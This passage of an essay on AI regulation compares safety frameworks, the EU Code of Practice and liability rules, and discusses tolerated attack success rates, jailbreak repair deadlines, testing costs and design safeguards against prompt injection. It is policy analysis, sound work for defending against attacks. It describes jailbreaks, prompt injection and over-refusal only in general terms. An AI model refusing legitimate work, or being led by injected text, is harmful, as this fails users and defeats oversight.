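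In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document on how its practices align with the EU's Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed conditions. In February, it introduced version 3.0 of its policy and called it a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4 from July, centres on a roadmap of planned safety work and regular reports on risk. Anthropic says the trust that oversees the company can request an outside review of these reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

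The change is controversial. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version is designed for flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favourable, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But GovAI points out that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic discloses about itself, and worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

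A promise that a company abandons under pressure gives little protection, but a flexible policy gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the company to. Outside reviewers can help if they can publish unwelcome findings, though they still need a standard for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

The next table compares the operative terms of four documents.

| Document | Attacker | Acceptable risk | Who judges it |
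|---|---|---|---|
| David C's advice for the NCSC | Anyone whose text the model reads | Whatever the system's security can "tolerate" | The system's owner |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | "Unauthorised third parties" | An "appropriate" level of robustness | The provider, then the authorities |
| The EU's Code of Practice | "Misuse actors relevant to" the scenario | Criteria that the developer sets and justifies | The developer, with outside evaluators and reports to the EU's AI Office |
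| OpenAI's framework | Those in OpenAI's own threat models | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI, with advice from an internal group |

### Writing the failure rate into the rule

Amer and colleagues propose a more explicit alternative. They argue that anyone writing a policy that defines forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect should assume that enforcement will make errors. They therefore recommend that the policy state which errors it tolerates and how often, under "a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary", and who reviews the mistakes. Their theorems show that errors are unavoidable for some policies, but do not establish how many are acceptable.

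The rule needs to limit wrongful refusals as well as forbidden outputs, because a model that refuses every request never produces a forbidden output. Amer and colleagues stress that wrongful refusals can also be dangerous. In their hypothetical examples, a security tool refuses to describe a weakness that a defender needs to fix, and a research tool withholds an idea that would lead to a treatment. Even so, a regulator that measured only forbidden outputs would give companies a reason to block too much.

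Someone then has to set the tolerated rate of successful attacks, but a fixed rate does not cap the total harm, which also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose lawmakers decide that successful attacks on a company's email assistant should cost its customers no more than £100,000 a year on average. If attackers mount 1,000 campaigns a year and each success costs £50,000, at most 0.2% of campaigns may succeed. If the number of campaigns rises to 10,000, the limit has to fall to 0.02%, although the assistant has not changed.

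A company has the most information for this calculation but not always the right incentives, since much of the loss may fall on other people. An elected government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. It will have to rely on uncertain figures for the number of attacks and the damage they do, but publishing those figures would at least give critics something more specific to dispute than the word "appropriate".

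Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of expert time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of campaigns succeed, testers need about 1,500 independent campaigns without a success. If each takes an expert seven hours, the test requires 10,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take about 60 years. Automated attackers are much cheaper, but a rate measured with them applies to human experts only if the two are equally good at attacking.

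The choice of tester matters as much as the number of tests, because a company can improve its score by hiring weak attackers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, 62% to 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce risk. Almost all thought such audits were technically feasible. The EU's Code generally requires outside evaluators, but if an early search finds nobody qualified, a developer can proceed without them and must allow for the extra uncertainty.

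Governments could run the tests themselves if they had the staff. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter supported expanding the AI safety unit of the EU's AI Office to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold.

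New attacks create the most serious difficulty, because a model that meets the limit one day may fail it the next if someone publishes a better attack. If the rule applied only on the day of the test, the certificate would quickly become worthless, but if it applied continuously, a company could break the law without changing anything. A sensible rule would set a deadline for correcting or withdrawing the model after a new attack appears, and require a new test by people who did not work on the correction.

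For a universal jailbreak, the deadline for fixing it may matter more than the failure rate. If attackers find four a year and the developer takes five days to fix each, the safeguard is ineffective for 20 days a year, whatever share of ordinary attacks it stops. Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce this to four days. A regulator can check repair times from records, but only for jailbreaks that someone notices.

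The Code already contains part of such a rule. Developers must list foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and update their report if one occurs. The update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", so the Code again leaves an important number unspecified.

Setting a tolerated rate of successful attacks is most useful for frequent harms of limited severity, such as leaks of ordinary business documents, because testers can measure the rate and companies can compensate the victims. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, an acceptable rate would be too low to confirm by testing, and after a single successful attack it would be too late to correct the estimate.

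### How other fields regulate uncertain risks

Many people object that governments regulate uncertain risks all the time. Aircraft regulators do not demand proof that an aeroplane will never crash. They set very low limits on the likelihood of catastrophic failure, require certain design practices and investigate accidents. On this view, a language model is another complicated machine, and lawmakers should stop waiting for perfect knowledge.

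The usual reply is that these hazards do not adapt to safeguards. Records of past storms help engineers predict future loads on a bridge because the weather does not change in response to the bridge's design. But an attacker studies the safeguard and picks the input most likely to defeat it.

This reply is a sound argument against copying numbers from engineering, but it does not show that adversarial risks are impossible to regulate. Testers rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand experts with a specified set of tools. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a nuclear power plant must repel, and tests the defences with mock attacks. Both approaches specify an attacker and test the defence against it, without claiming that the defence is unbreakable.

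A rating in hours would be less reliable for a language model than for a safe. A burglar who opens one safe still has to work on the next, but anyone can copy a successful prompt. Testers can list the tools a burglar is likely to carry, but not all the wordings an attacker might try. The rating would therefore need frequent retesting and a plan for when an attack becomes public. The Code's definition of a well-funded thief shows that regulators can describe an AI attacker in concrete terms.

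### Precaution, incidents, design and liability

Some critics would require developers to show that the most dangerous systems are safe before putting them on the market. Guaranteed Safe AI takes this approach. The Code also recognises a role for the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The case for precaution is strongest for irreversible harms, because society may not survive to learn from them.

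No developer can now prove how a large language model will behave under attack, so strictly requiring proof would amount to a ban on useful applications as well as harmful ones. The requirement might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Rescorla notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many kinds of misuse. Staged access is a milder precaution. The Code's example is offering a model to vetted users first and admitting more as evidence accumulates.

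Other policymakers prefer to start with light rules and tighten them after incidents. Under the Code, a developer must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. In the 2024 survey, between 70% and 91% of experts judged incident reporting and the sharing of security information effective, depending on the risk.

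Rules tied to incidents suit problems that are common, visible and small enough to survive, but are much weaker against attacks that leave few traces. Reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that investigates carefully will have more to report than one that does not look. The Code tries to limit this by requiring developers to search for incidents, keep records, and report any patterns their monitoring has detected that are linked to an incident, such as a series of near misses. Even with these requirements, evidence from a rare catastrophe would come too late to justify a rule that might have prevented it.

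Lawmakers can also regulate the design of a system instead of its behaviour. They could require a separate program to check the recipient before any agent that reads messages from strangers can make a payment. An inspector could verify this without estimating how often attackers fool the model, and the requirement would remain useful when new jailbreaks appeared. David C likewise recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

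A required design can become outdated, and it may block harmless tasks, as CaMeL's results show. Detailed rules could also favour companies whose products already fit them. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by specifying the protection, such as an independent check on every payment, and letting engineers choose how to provide it. This is the most promising approach for agents that handle money or private data, because an inspector can verify compliance, but it does little to prevent harm from what a chatbot says.

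Human approval does not easily substitute for behavioural guarantees. Amer and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what the system does. A law that merely requires someone to click "approve" may shift the blame to that person without making the system safer.

Liability rules would leave companies to estimate how likely their models are to cause harm. A developer that had to pay for that harm would have a reason to make the estimate and to spend money on prevention. It also knows far more about its own systems than a regulator does. Christodorescu and colleagues report that China makes providers of generative AI services liable for their outputs. When a service produces illegal content, the provider must also notify the authorities, suspend the system and retrain or modify it.

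Courts would still have to decide who was responsible. A successful prompt injection may involve the developer of the model, the company that built the agent, the customer who gave it too many permissions and an attacker nobody can identify. If the agent kept no record of what it had read, the victim may be unable to prove what happened. Clear rules on keeping records and dividing responsibility would make liability work better.

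Liability also gives companies too little incentive to prevent losses larger than they could pay. Suppose a developer worth £1 billion creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a £100 billion disaster. The expected harm is £100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only £1 million a year. Lawmakers could require it to insure against the full amount, but the insurer would need the risk estimate that lawmakers lacked.
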